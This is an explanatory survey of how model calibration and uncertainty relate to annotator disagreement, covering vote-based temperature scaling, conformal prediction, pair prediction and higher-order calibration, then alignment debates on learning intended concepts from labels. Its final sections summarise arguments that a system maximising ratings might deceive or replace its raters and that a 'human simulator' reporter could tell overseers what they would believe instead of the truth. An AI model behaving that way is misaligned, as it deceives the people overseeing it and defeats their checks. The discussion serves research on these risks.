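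The distance between a model's predictions and the annotators' votes can reveal errors that cancel out in ECE, which averages over pictures. Suppose annotators all label the same half of a set of pictures "dog" and split evenly between "dog" and "cat" on the other half. A model that gives "dog" 75% for every picture has an ECE of zero against the labels of randomly chosen annotators, because 75% of those labels are "dog". But its distance from the votes is 0.25 on every picture.

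Temperature scaling also brought RoBERTa's average confidence into line with its accuracy, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very large errors but also fewer near-perfect matches, since a higher temperature lowers confidence even when annotators are nearly unanimous. To find out how small the distances could realistically be, Baan and colleagues used 20 of the 100 votes for each pair to predict all 100. These predictions were much closer than RoBERTa's, with or without scaling, though they had an advantage because the 20 votes were among the 100 being predicted.

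The main drawback of this measure is the cost of collecting the many votes each example needs for a reliable estimate of how people divide. Like soft labels, it treats annotators as one population, even if they belong to groups with different standards.

### Why majority labels favour overconfidence

Temperature scaling itself needs labels, which are usually majority labels too. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that majority labels make the chosen temperature too low, which leaves the model too confident about what annotators would say.

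The slope of the loss shows why. Let zₖ be the model's score for class k, pₖ its probability after scaling, and tₖ the target. With majority labels, tₖ is 1 for the majority class and 0 for the others. With votes, it is the share of annotators who chose the class. Differentiating the loss with respect to 1/T and setting the result to zero gives, when summed over all examples,

Σ pₖzₖ = Σ tₖzₖ

Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the highest-scoring class, which raises the left side. If the majority class has the highest score, the right side is larger for majority labels than for votes, because votes also give weight to lower-scoring classes. Majority labels therefore require a lower temperature.

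For example, suppose a model gives two classes scores of 3 and 0, and annotators split 70:30 in favour of the first. With votes, the right side of the equation is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so the two sides match when the model gives the first class a probability of 70%, at a temperature of about 3.5. With majority labels, the right side is 3. Matching it would require a probability of 100%, so the best temperature shrinks towards zero.

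Real models sometimes rank the wrong class first, which keeps the temperature from falling that far. Suppose annotators split 70:30 on every example and a model finds the majority label 90% of the time, with no sign of when it is wrong. If the model is calibrated to majority labels, its confidence will be 90%, but a randomly chosen annotator would agree with it only 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% of the time.

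Tao and colleagues prove their result for a group of ambiguous examples that share a majority class, and assume that the model's confidence in this class is already higher than the share of annotators who chose it. The equation above suggests that the more important condition is that the model usually ranks the majority class first. When it prefers a minority class, majority labels raise the temperature more than votes do.

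They also argue that the error grows as annotators become more divided, which assumes that the model's confidence does not depend on how much they disagree. If a model were less confident on divisive examples, as one would want, the error would grow more slowly or not at all. But the error rose steadily with disagreement in the three combinations of model and dataset that Tao and colleagues plot.

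### The toy experiment

Tao and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data, where they could set the annotators' views exactly. They generated points in three clusters on a plane. Annotators all agreed on the outer two clusters but split 70:30 between two classes on the middle one, so the majority label hid their disagreement. The researchers trained a small network on majority labels, then adjusted its confidence by three standard methods, also using majority labels.

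| Method | ECE against majority labels | ECE against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

The last column shows the average ECE over 100 draws, each using one label per point drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. All three methods made the network look better calibrated by one standard but worse by the other. The remaining error was mostly in the middle cluster. If the clusters were equal in size, complete confidence everywhere would give an error of 0.30 / 3, or 10%, which is close to the three methods' results.

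The best temperature in this experiment was 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. Larger networks trained on real data are usually overconfident before calibration, so their best temperature is above 1 even with majority labels. Calibrating with those labels then moves the model's probabilities towards the annotators' vote shares, but not far enough. On CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, the best temperature for one network was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the votes.

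### How much do annotators' votes help?

The next table shows the ECE against annotators on the two datasets with real human votes. Both temperature columns use the same method, which adjusts a single number, the temperature. They differ only in the labels used to choose it. The last column uses Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that can also adjust the classes separately.

| Dataset and model | No adjustment | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from votes | Dirichlet calibration from votes |
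|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | 4.97% | 4.29% | 1.51% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10H, ViT-B/16 | 4.99% | 4.48% | 0.85% | 0.72% |
| ChaosNLI, RoBERTa-large | 27.79% | 10.55% | 3.22% | 2.57% |
| ChaosNLI, DeBERTa-v3 | 35.97% | 11.63% | 3.45% | 3.19% |

Tao and colleagues report that Dirichlet calibration with votes reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Both the lowest and highest figures come from photographs of skin conditions with simulated annotators, whose disagreement depended only on the condition, not on how clear the picture was. With real votes, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

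With majority labels, Dirichlet calibration did slightly worse than a single temperature in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, even though it is the more flexible method. This supports the view that the labels are the main problem.

This kind of calibration does not require dozens of votes per example. In every test, one randomly chosen vote per example gave an error within 0.6 percentage points of the error from using all the votes. This works because single votes preserve the annotators' proportions on average, and the method estimates only one temperature. A dataset with one label per example from a random annotator is therefore better suited to this kind of calibration than one that keeps only majority labels, even though the majority labels cost more to produce.

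*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports a similar gap for smaller models, with 11 to 44 million parameters for images and 66 to 340 million for language. Dogah measured fit with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature chosen with votes gave a better score than one chosen with majority labels, by 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.045 to 0.134 on ChaosNLI.

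All nine differences favour the votes, which is unsurprising because Dogah chose the vote-based temperature to minimise this score. The large differences on ChaosNLI are also hard to attribute to majority voting, because the two temperatures were chosen on different sets of examples. Dogah chose the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set, but the vote-based temperature on half of the ChaosNLI test examples, which Nie and colleagues had selected because people disagreed about them. In five of the six language tests, the vote-based temperature gave a lower ECE even against majority labels. If both temperatures had been chosen on similar examples, the majority-label temperature should normally have given the lower ECE against those labels.

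Dogah also tested whether the gap grows with model size. It grew on CIFAR-10H and on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, but on the MNLI part it shrank from 0.134 for the smallest model to 0.074 for the largest. He considers the MNLI results inconclusive because the models were only 50% to 53% accurate, which he calls near chance, although guessing among three classes would give 33%. The SNLI results do not isolate the effect of size either, because the largest model was 53% accurate and the smallest was 75% accurate.

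### How much can majority labels achieve?

When a model starts out very overconfident, adjusting its confidence using only majority labels can bring its predictions much closer to the annotators' votes. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 abusive Instagram comments that five annotators had rated for severity. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained a model on the majority ratings and measured how much closer each adjustment brought its predictions to the votes.

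| Adjustment | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature from majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible method, majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| More flexible method, votes | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on votes, then adjusting with votes | 0.137 | 70% |

The best possible score was 0.069 instead of zero because five votes are a small sample, and even someone who knew exactly how all potential annotators would split could not predict those five votes perfectly. On two other datasets, one about irony and one about abuse directed at chatbots, the flexible method fitted to votes did no better than a temperature fitted to majority labels.

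These results seem less favourable to votes than those of Tao and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from the measure. In Tao and colleagues' own results for RoBERTa-large on ChaosNLI, a temperature fitted to majority labels lowered the Brier score from 0.650 to 0.537, and one fitted to votes lowered it to 0.520. By this measure, majority labels achieved 87% of the improvement that a temperature could bring, even though they left the ECE against annotators three times as high as votes did.

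The ECE can be close to zero when a model's confidence is right on average. The Brier score also counts the mismatch on each example, and a single temperature cannot remove most of that mismatch. Choosing the temperature with votes corrects the general level of confidence but does not help the model identify which examples divide people. In Bisharat and colleagues' data, the predictions were furthest from the votes on unanimous comments, because models rarely gave near-certain predictions there.

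Their irony dataset also recorded annotators' gender. A model trained on the individual votes matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but it still matched one group's judgements better than the other's. A single distribution per comment cannot show that one group would mostly call the comment ironic while the other mostly would not.

### Prediction sets that leave out experts' answers

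Some systems return a set of possible classes instead of one class with a confidence. In conformal prediction, a researcher chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, say 73% of the time. The researcher takes the probability the model gave to the correct label of each example in a calibration set, and finds the threshold that about 73% of these probabilities reach. For a new example, the set contains every class whose probability reaches the threshold. If the new examples and their labels come from the same source as the calibration examples, the sets will contain the correct label at least 73% of the time on average, even if the model is poor.

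The guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to set the threshold. If experts split 70:30 on every case, a set containing only the majority's answer would cover the majority label every time but only 70% of the experts' opinions.

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this problem on 1,949 cases of skin disease with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had looked at photographs of each case and ranked the conditions they considered plausible. The researchers gave each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, then added up the weights for each condition and scaled the totals to sum to one.

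When Stutz and colleagues set the threshold using only the condition with the highest expert weight, the prediction sets contained that condition 73% of the time, as intended, but covered only 62% of the total expert weight. In one ambiguous case, the set omitted melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, although experts had listed it.

The researchers drew ten labels at random for each calibration case, in proportion to the experts' weights, and used those labels to set the threshold. This raised average coverage of expert opinion to 73% and increased the average set from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. A longer list is less convenient for a doctor, but the shorter one had left out conditions that experts considered plausible.

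Drawing several labels per case makes the result depend less on which labels happen to be drawn, but it weakens the mathematical guarantee. If the permitted failure rate is α, guaranteed coverage falls from at least 1 − α with one label per case to 1 − 2α with several. For a target of 73%, the guarantee falls to 46%, although coverage stayed close to the target in the experiments. Stutz and colleagues recover almost the full guarantee by setting aside some of the calibration cases for a correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a later method that guarantees 1 − α with several labels per case. All these guarantees are averages over many cases, so coverage for a particular patient may be below 73%.

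### When the majority label is the right standard

A model's confidence can estimate either how likely its answer is to be correct or how a population of annotators would divide. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two purposes in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. For prescriptive labelling, in which the designer intends one answer per example, they accept training a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

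A blurred photograph of a cat has a correct label even if 30% of people choose "dog". A model that recognises such cats every time should be nearly certain. Lowering its confidence to 70% would help it predict human mistakes, but it would understate how likely the animal is to be a cat. One of Tao and colleagues' networks classified 97.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. If it reported 97% confidence, it could still look overconfident compared with annotators' votes, because individual people make more mistakes on the blurred pictures.

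Majority voting can also correct mistakes, making the label more accurate than a randomly chosen vote. If each annotator has a 70% chance of being right about a two-way choice, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five will be right 84% of the time and the majority of 51 more than 99% of the time.

This defence depends on the mistakes being independent. ImageNet's workers tended to make the same mistake about pet ferrets, so more votes from similar workers would not have corrected it. A model can be perfectly calibrated to such labels and still assign high confidence to the wrong animal.

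In the skin-disease study, there is usually a correct diagnosis, but confirming it can require invasive and expensive tests. Stutz and colleagues therefore promise only to cover what experts would say. If 30% of dermatologists suspect melanoma, the chance that the patient has it could be higher or lower than 30%. Finding out how the share of dermatologists who suspect a disease relates to the chance that the patient has it would require test results for at least some patients.

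## Can a calibrated model tell an ambiguous category from its own ignorance?

A classifier that gives a photograph 50% for "desk" and 50% for "monitor" may be perfectly calibrated, but these numbers do not show why it is unsure. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The photograph shows both objects, and the annotator had to choose one.
- The two names overlap, as "laptop" and "notebook" do.
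- The photograph is too blurred or too closely cropped for anyone to tell.
- People would agree on the label, but the model has not learned what they base it on.

A better model would help only in the last case. Statisticians use *epistemic* uncertainty to mean doubt that a model could remove by learning more, and *aleatoric* uncertainty to mean doubt that would remain even for a perfect model.

### Separate probabilities for each class

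Softmax probabilities sum to 100%, so "desk" and "monitor" cannot both have a probability near 100%. A model can instead give each class a separate yes-or-no probability. The best prediction for "desk" is then the share of similar photographs whose labels include "desk". If annotators always record both objects, the model can give 100% to each.

If the dataset keeps only one label per photograph, half of these photographs count as "no" for "desk" and the other half as "no" for "monitor", so the best prediction is 50% for each, as with softmax. If annotators record both objects in 60% of the photographs and pick one at random in the rest, the best prediction rises to 80% for each.

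Complete labels therefore help when objects appear together or when two names both apply. If a probability stays at 50% for some other reason, complete labels don't explain it. Two separate probabilities of 50% also don't show whether the model predicts exactly one of the objects, or both half the time and neither the other half.

### Why one label per image is not enough

Suppose every photograph in a dataset shows a desk and a monitor, and each annotator must choose one label. Under one rule, annotators toss a coin. Under another, they name the object closer to the camera, which is the desk in half of the photographs. The model cannot detect distance, so it cannot distinguish the photographs from one another.

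With one label per photograph, both rules label half the photographs "desk" and half "monitor", with no pattern that the model can detect. Predicting 50% for each label is calibrated and has the same loss under both rules. More photographs would not help tell the rules apart. A better model might learn to judge distance, and its higher accuracy would then reveal which rule was used. But if no model does better, there could still be a pattern that is too hard for the models researchers have tried.

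A second label for each photograph, from another annotator working independently, separates the two cases.

| Labels for one photograph | Annotators toss a coin | Annotators name the closer object |
|---|---|---|
| Both "desk" | 25% | 50% |
| Both "monitor" | 25% | 50% |
| One of each | 50% | 0% |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. When a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast, doctors may disagree about those scans, or the scans may be a mixture of clear cases, some needing a cast and others not, that the model cannot tell apart. Comparing two doctors' opinions on each scan shows which explanation is right.

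Real datasets usually fall between these extremes. If 80% of annotators would say "desk" for half of the photographs and 20% for the other half, two annotators will agree 68% of the time.

Pairs of labels are not enough to tell the first three reasons in the list above apart, because annotators can disagree in all three cases. If annotators may instead give several labels and draw a box around each object, as in ReImageNet, their answers can show whether the labels belong to one object or two.

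### Learning from pairs of labels

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They compare the model to a student who can copy from a neighbour. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by copying, so the benefit of copying measures what the student doesn't know.

The model learns to predict two independent labels for each input, using ordinary cross-entropy loss on the pair. Let p(y) be the probability it gives to label y as the first answer, and p(y | y) the probability it gives to y as the second answer once the first is known to be y. Johnson and colleagues calculate

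V = p(y) × (p(y | y) − p(y))

When each annotator tosses a coin to choose a label, the two labels are independent, so V for "desk" is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. When they name the closer object, the second label always matches the first, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

Let t be the share of annotators who would choose y for a particular input. V measures how much t varies among inputs that get the same predictions from the model. If the model's pair predictions are calibrated, p(y) is the average of t over these inputs, and the predicted probability that both labels are y is the average of t². V is the second average minus the square of the first, which is the variance of t. Since p(y) is the average of t, V is also the average squared difference between the model's probability and the annotators' true share.

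This guarantees that at most 5% of inputs have a true share further than √(V/0.05) from the model's probability. If V is 0.0005, the model is within 10 percentage points of the true share for at least 95% of inputs. The guarantee requires calibrated pair predictions, and it holds on average over many inputs, so it can fail for a particular one. For questions with two possible answers, Johnson and colleagues show how to widen the intervals using a separate set of inputs with two labels each. The adjusted intervals are valid with high probability even if the original model was badly calibrated.

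### Tests of pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, whose photographs have about 51 votes each. They trained networks first on a version of CIFAR-10 with three annotators per image, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture.

The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error against the annotators' shares, added up over the classes.

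| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, treating all doubt as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for uncertainty estimates | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

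Comparing several networks is a popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but here the estimate stayed at 0.014 while the actual error nearly tripled. Networks that share a weakness can all make the same wrong prediction. The pair predictors' estimates were much closer to the actual error, and their accuracy was about the same as that of similar networks without pair prediction. Their advantage did not come from extra data, because the other methods received the same two labels as separate examples.

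The researchers also trained a 19-million-parameter language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct answers varied in wording and content, so even a well-informed model would give any one sentence a low probability. To correct for this, they divided the probability the model gave a sentence by the probability it gave the same sentence after seeing it as a first answer.

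For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, the probability of "That's spelled S E V E N" rose from 0.2% to 2.4%, a before-to-after ratio of 0.09. The probability of "That's an even number" rose from 2.5% to 4.8%, a ratio of 0.53. These ratios are close to the chances that each statement would be true as a guess, which are one in ten and one in two.

If the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. The results were usually within this limit, but some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few malformed sentences had ratios of around 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore rejected sentences whose ratio was far from 1 in either direction. This filtered out false statements as well as or better than the other methods they tried.

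In a third experiment, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts who could always see a dangerous patch of a frozen lake, while the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would make the model cross the lake at random when the patch was hidden. Both expert routes in a training pair avoided the same patch, so the pair predictions showed that the choice of route depended on something the model could not see. Rejecting routes that depended on it left only those that went around the lake.

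### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two labels per input to any number, k. Their model predicts a mixture, which describes how the share of annotators choosing each label varies among inputs the model cannot tell apart. If annotators toss a coin, the correct mixture puts every photograph at 50% "desk". If they name the closer object, it puts half the photographs at 100% and half at 0%. A model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it predicts matches the real mixture across all the inputs that receive that prediction.

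Two labels per photograph reveal the average and variance of the shares, but different mixtures can have the same average and variance. In the earlier example, half of the photographs were at 80% and half at 20%. Another dataset could have 64% of its photographs at 50%, 18% at 0% and 18% at 100%. Two annotators would agree 68% of the time in both datasets. But if ten annotators labeled each photograph, they would all agree on about 11% of the photographs in the first dataset and 36% in the second.

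Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per input are enough to estimate average ambiguity when an input's ambiguity is scored as 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of annotators who would give it a particular label. Dong and colleagues used the same formula for written rules. The score is twice the chance that two annotators disagree. Other measures of ambiguity can need many more labels.

Ahdritz and colleagues' method works with an existing classifier, without retraining. It groups inputs that receive similar predictions, collects several labels for some inputs in each group, and uses the observed label shares as the group's mixture. On CIFAR-10H, with a network trained on single labels, the estimates of ambiguity improved as the number of labels per image grew, and using more than two clearly helped.

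When the method attributed its uncertainty about an image mostly to the model, the image showed an object at an odd angle or in close-up, but people could identify it easily. When it attributed the uncertainty mostly to ambiguity, the image was usually of poor quality. One exception was an image of a cat in a person's arms, which looks clear but had divided the annotators.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *ProbabilityBench* that raw shares from a few labels can be misleading. They simulated companies with known probabilities of default, so they could compare the estimated mixtures with the truth. With two labels per company, the estimated mixture was within 0.017 of the mixture two labels should produce, but 0.144 away from the true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger error comes from sampling. If every company has the same 50% chance of default, two labels will show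 0% for a quarter of them, 50% for half and 100% for the rest. Using more labels per company brought the estimate closer to the true probabilities.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check that needs only one label per input. Among inputs with the same predicted mixture, the share of positive labels should equal the mixture's average. This can catch errors that cancel out when we pool mixtures with the same average but different spreads. But the check tests only the average, so a model could pass with the wrong spread. In the coin-toss example, a model would pass even if it predicted that half the photographs were definitely "desk" and half definitely "monitor".

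The main obstacle is getting the labels. Some events, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once, so they can't provide a second label. The number of possible label combinations also grows quickly, as does the amount of data needed for the guarantee. Two labels can form 55 combinations with ten classes, but 500,500 with ImageNet's 1,000. There is also no way to get a pair from one label. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which applies pair prediction to numerical answers, shows that a model trained with one answer per input can estimate only the total uncertainty.

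### Do language models know when a question has several answers?

Researchers often estimate a language model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that this works only when a question has one correct answer. When asked to name a medicine for type 2 diabetes, a model may vary its answers because it has learned that doctors prescribe several. The same variation would show that the model hasn't learned the answer if the question were which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes, because only insulin is correct.

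There is a proof that no calculation based only on a model's answer probabilities can distinguish an ambiguous category from the model's own ignorance. A model that assigns a probability of one third to each of three answers could be exactly right about a question with three equally good answers, or it could be guessing at a question with only one. Comparing several models does not solve the problem either. If each model is confident in a different valid answer, their disagreement looks like ignorance even if their average is exactly right.

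Tomov and colleagues tested seven methods on six language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They used 3,021 questions that can have several correct answers, and estimated the correct proportions from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", for example, the proportions were 36% fuel, 35% heat and 29% oxygen. Each method was scored on how well it ranked questions by the distance between the model's answers and the correct proportions, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

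| Questions | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| Possibly several correct answers | 0.49 to 0.67 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods ranked the model's errors in roughly the wrong order. This is strong evidence against using varied answers as a sign of ignorance. However, the Wikipedia proportions are a questionable standard, because a model that knows all three parts of the fire triangle but always answers "oxygen" would count as ignorant.

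*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) addresses questions that are themselves unclear, such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" It estimates ambiguity from the question's plausible interpretations, without generating answers, so the estimate depends less on the model's knowledge. The paper reports that this detects ambiguity better and more efficiently. The method would not help with the fire triangle question, which is clear but has three answers.

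Tomov and colleagues suggest training language models to represent their uncertainty, and cite the work on pairs and higher-order calibration as examples. They did not test this suggestion. The language model in Johnson and colleagues' experiment learned only one artificial task and was hundreds of times smaller than Tomov and colleagues' models.

### Does the doubt fall within a human category?

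Without repeated labels, researchers can still examine which classes a model confuses. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's probabilities with an existing human-built hierarchy, such as WordNet or a classification of diseases. It adds up the probabilities of related classes to get the probability of their broader category.

For example, CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, groups poppies, roses, tulips, orchids and sunflowers under "flowers". Suppose a model gives two photographs these probabilities.

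| Class | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Poppy | 45% | 45% |
| Tulip | 30% | 5% |
| Rose | 20% | 0% |
| Sweet pepper | 0% | 40% |
| Other classes that are not flowers | 5% | 10% |
| **All flowers** | **95%** | **50%** |

The model is equally confident in "poppy" for both photographs. In the first, it is nearly certain that the image shows a flower and unsure only which one. In the second, it may be relying on the colour red. Boggust and colleagues found that most of an image classifier's mistakes confused things from different human categories, and that it had learned to separate images by visual features such as colour instead of by biology or use.

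The same calculation works on labels. Four medical experts used it to examine how staff had assigned diagnosis codes in a collection of hospital records, and found that the codes did not always follow the World Health Organization's hierarchy. The mismatches also pointed to known problems in the hierarchy, some of which the organization has since addressed.

The method shows where a model is uncertain, but not why. Boggust and colleagues deliberately treat ambiguity and ignorance alike, because both affect how the model will behave. The result also depends on the hierarchy. If a hierarchy lists desks under furniture and monitors under electronics, confusing the two would look like a serious mistake, even when both are in the picture. Confusing a pet ferret with an endangered black-footed ferret would look minor, because both belong to the weasel family.

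### When annotators agree on the wrong category

Pair prediction and higher-order calibration treat the annotators' answers as the truth. Suppose every annotator labels pet ferrets "black-footed ferret". A model that has learned this pattern will give the label 100% both before and after it sees the first annotator's answer, so V is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The correct mixture also puts every pet ferret at 100% "black-footed ferret". By these measures there is neither ambiguity nor ignorance, although the designer meant the label for a different species.

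The labels in a pair must also be independent. ImageNet's workers all judged the label that the search query had proposed, so two of them might agree only because neither saw the alternatives.

Collecting more votes in the same way would not expose either problem. A zoologist could expose them by labelling even a small sample of the photographs, because the zoologist's answers would differ consistently from the annotators'. Someone would still have to decide which set of answers expresses the intended concept.

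## Can labelled examples pick out the intended concept?

Suppose the designer hires the zoologist, decides that "black-footed ferret" means the endangered species, and corrects every label. The training set still contains a limited number of photographs, and more than one concept will fit them. Some AI safety researchers argue from this that labelled examples alone cannot teach an AI system what its designers mean. Others reply that a model that has already learned a lot about the world needs only rough labels to find the right concept.

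### Many concepts fit the same examples

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making what they learned the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky responded in *Magical Categories* (2008) that he expected such a system to fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would easily tell these from human smiles.

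Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two pictures apart, but argued that classifying them is a different task. Telling them apart only requires noticing that their pixels differ, while classifying them requires knowing which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that information. If the positive examples are human smiles and the negative examples are frowns, cats and boats, they fit both the concept "human smile" and a broader one that includes molecular smiley faces. The machine could learn either, depending on how it generalises, and the correct one is whichever the designer wants.

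Many concepts can fit the same labelled examples. Suppose objects differ in only three yes-or-no features, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of object. A concept puts each kind inside or outside the category, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Labels for four of the kinds rule out all but 16. Of those 16, eight include any given unlabelled kind and eight exclude it, so the labels alone give no information about new cases. For black-and-white images 256 pixels square, Yudkowsky counts 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of concepts is 2 raised to that number. A learner can generalise to new cases only if it has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the concepts that fit over others.

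He illustrates the danger with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 further photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The 100 further photographs could not reveal this because they had the same pattern, as would test images from the two online shops in the earlier laptop example.

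Some new cases also raise questions that nobody considered when labelling the old ones. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece cannot teach a machine whether to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because life support did not exist then. Yudkowsky concludes that the main difficulty is communication, because people cannot convey the boundaries of a category like "good" through any set of examples they could give an AI during its development.

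The counting argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that neural networks have the wrong one. Most of the concepts that fit a training set generalise badly, so a learner that picked among them at random would fail on ordinary photographs too. Neural networks do well on such photographs, even though the same networks can memorise random labels. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made this objection in a comment many years later, and reported that a language model had given the right answer about molecular smiley faces. Paul Crowley replied that a model trained to please human raters would give that answer whatever its goal was. Turner's example shows that current models can represent the distinction Hibbard had in mind, but not whether a particular set of labelled smiles would train a model to use it.

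### Learning the raters' errors

In the smile example, every label is correct and the trouble comes from cases that nobody labelled. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), adds an argument about wrong labels. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.) Item 20 of this list of reasons to expect catastrophe runs as follows:

1. Human raters make systematic errors, which are regular enough to describe briefly and predict.
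2. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors.
3. A model that learns the ratings faithfully learns an inaccurate version of what people want.
4. A system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximised them would kill the raters.

The second and third steps follow from the earlier derivation, in which a model minimises its loss by matching the labelling procedure. The fourth requires a system that searches for actions that would get high ratings and is capable enough to find extreme ones. A photograph classifier trained on mislabelled ferrets makes mistakes about ferrets, but it does not search for the pictures on which its labellers were most wrong. Item 18 of *AGI Ruin* points out that one way to get a high rating is to deceive or replace the person who gives it.

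Item 21 explains why Yudkowsky expects abilities to generalise better than values. Training can correct a system's false belief about the world because the belief makes its predictions fail, but no prediction fails when the system has learned a goal that matches the designer's on every training case and differs elsewhere.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the labeller

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the most detailed version of this problem. It describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a sequence of actions. People want to choose actions that keep the diamond safe, but a thief could place a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras. The predictor may represent this tampering internally, since it has to model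 events in the vault to forecast the video.

The researchers therefore want to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases where people can work out the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. One, the direct translator, reports what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video.

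| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person watching the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the video shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Adding cases like the third would make things worse if people labelled them from the video, because only the human simulator would then match every label. Leaving these cases out keeps the labels correct, but which reporter the model learns then depends on which is easier to find in training.

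Even if training favours simpler models, it may not favour the direct translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a predictor that represents the world in terms very different from ours, perhaps as the positions of molecules. Translating its state into statements about diamonds could be more complicated than simulating a person. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal that had a plausible way to fail. By that standard, their argument is a reason not to rely on labels, but it is not an estimate of how often a human simulator would emerge.

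*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies the contrast to trees. People have some way of judging whether an object is a tree, but a good enough fake can fool them. A model that predicts people's behaviour benefits more from learning this fallible method than from learning whether the object really is a tree, because the method determines what people will call a tree. The intended concept may not be well defined. One could define it as the judgement a person would reach after unlimited study of biology, but study might never lead to a final answer, or might lead different people to different answers.

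The essay also gives the main reason for optimism. If the real category is useful for predicting the world, a model may have learned it already, and using it could take less computation than simulating a person's judgement. The essay predicts that this will become less likely as models grow more capable and represent the world less like we do.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". He defines an abstraction as a summary of a system that omits most details but keeps whatever is relevant to things far away. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the machine needs little more than the gear's angle of rotation. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has many such summaries, that they are mostly the ones people use, and that a wide range of learners will find them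 because they are useful for prediction.

A model may need far fewer labels if it has already learned the intended concept. In *Alignment by Default* (2020), Wentworth describes a system that first learns about the world from unlabelled data and then uses labels to find the right concept among those it already has. If it has a thousand candidates and each label rules out half of those that remain, ten labels would leave about one. Some wrong labels would do little harm, provided that the intended concept still fits the labels better than the other candidates do.

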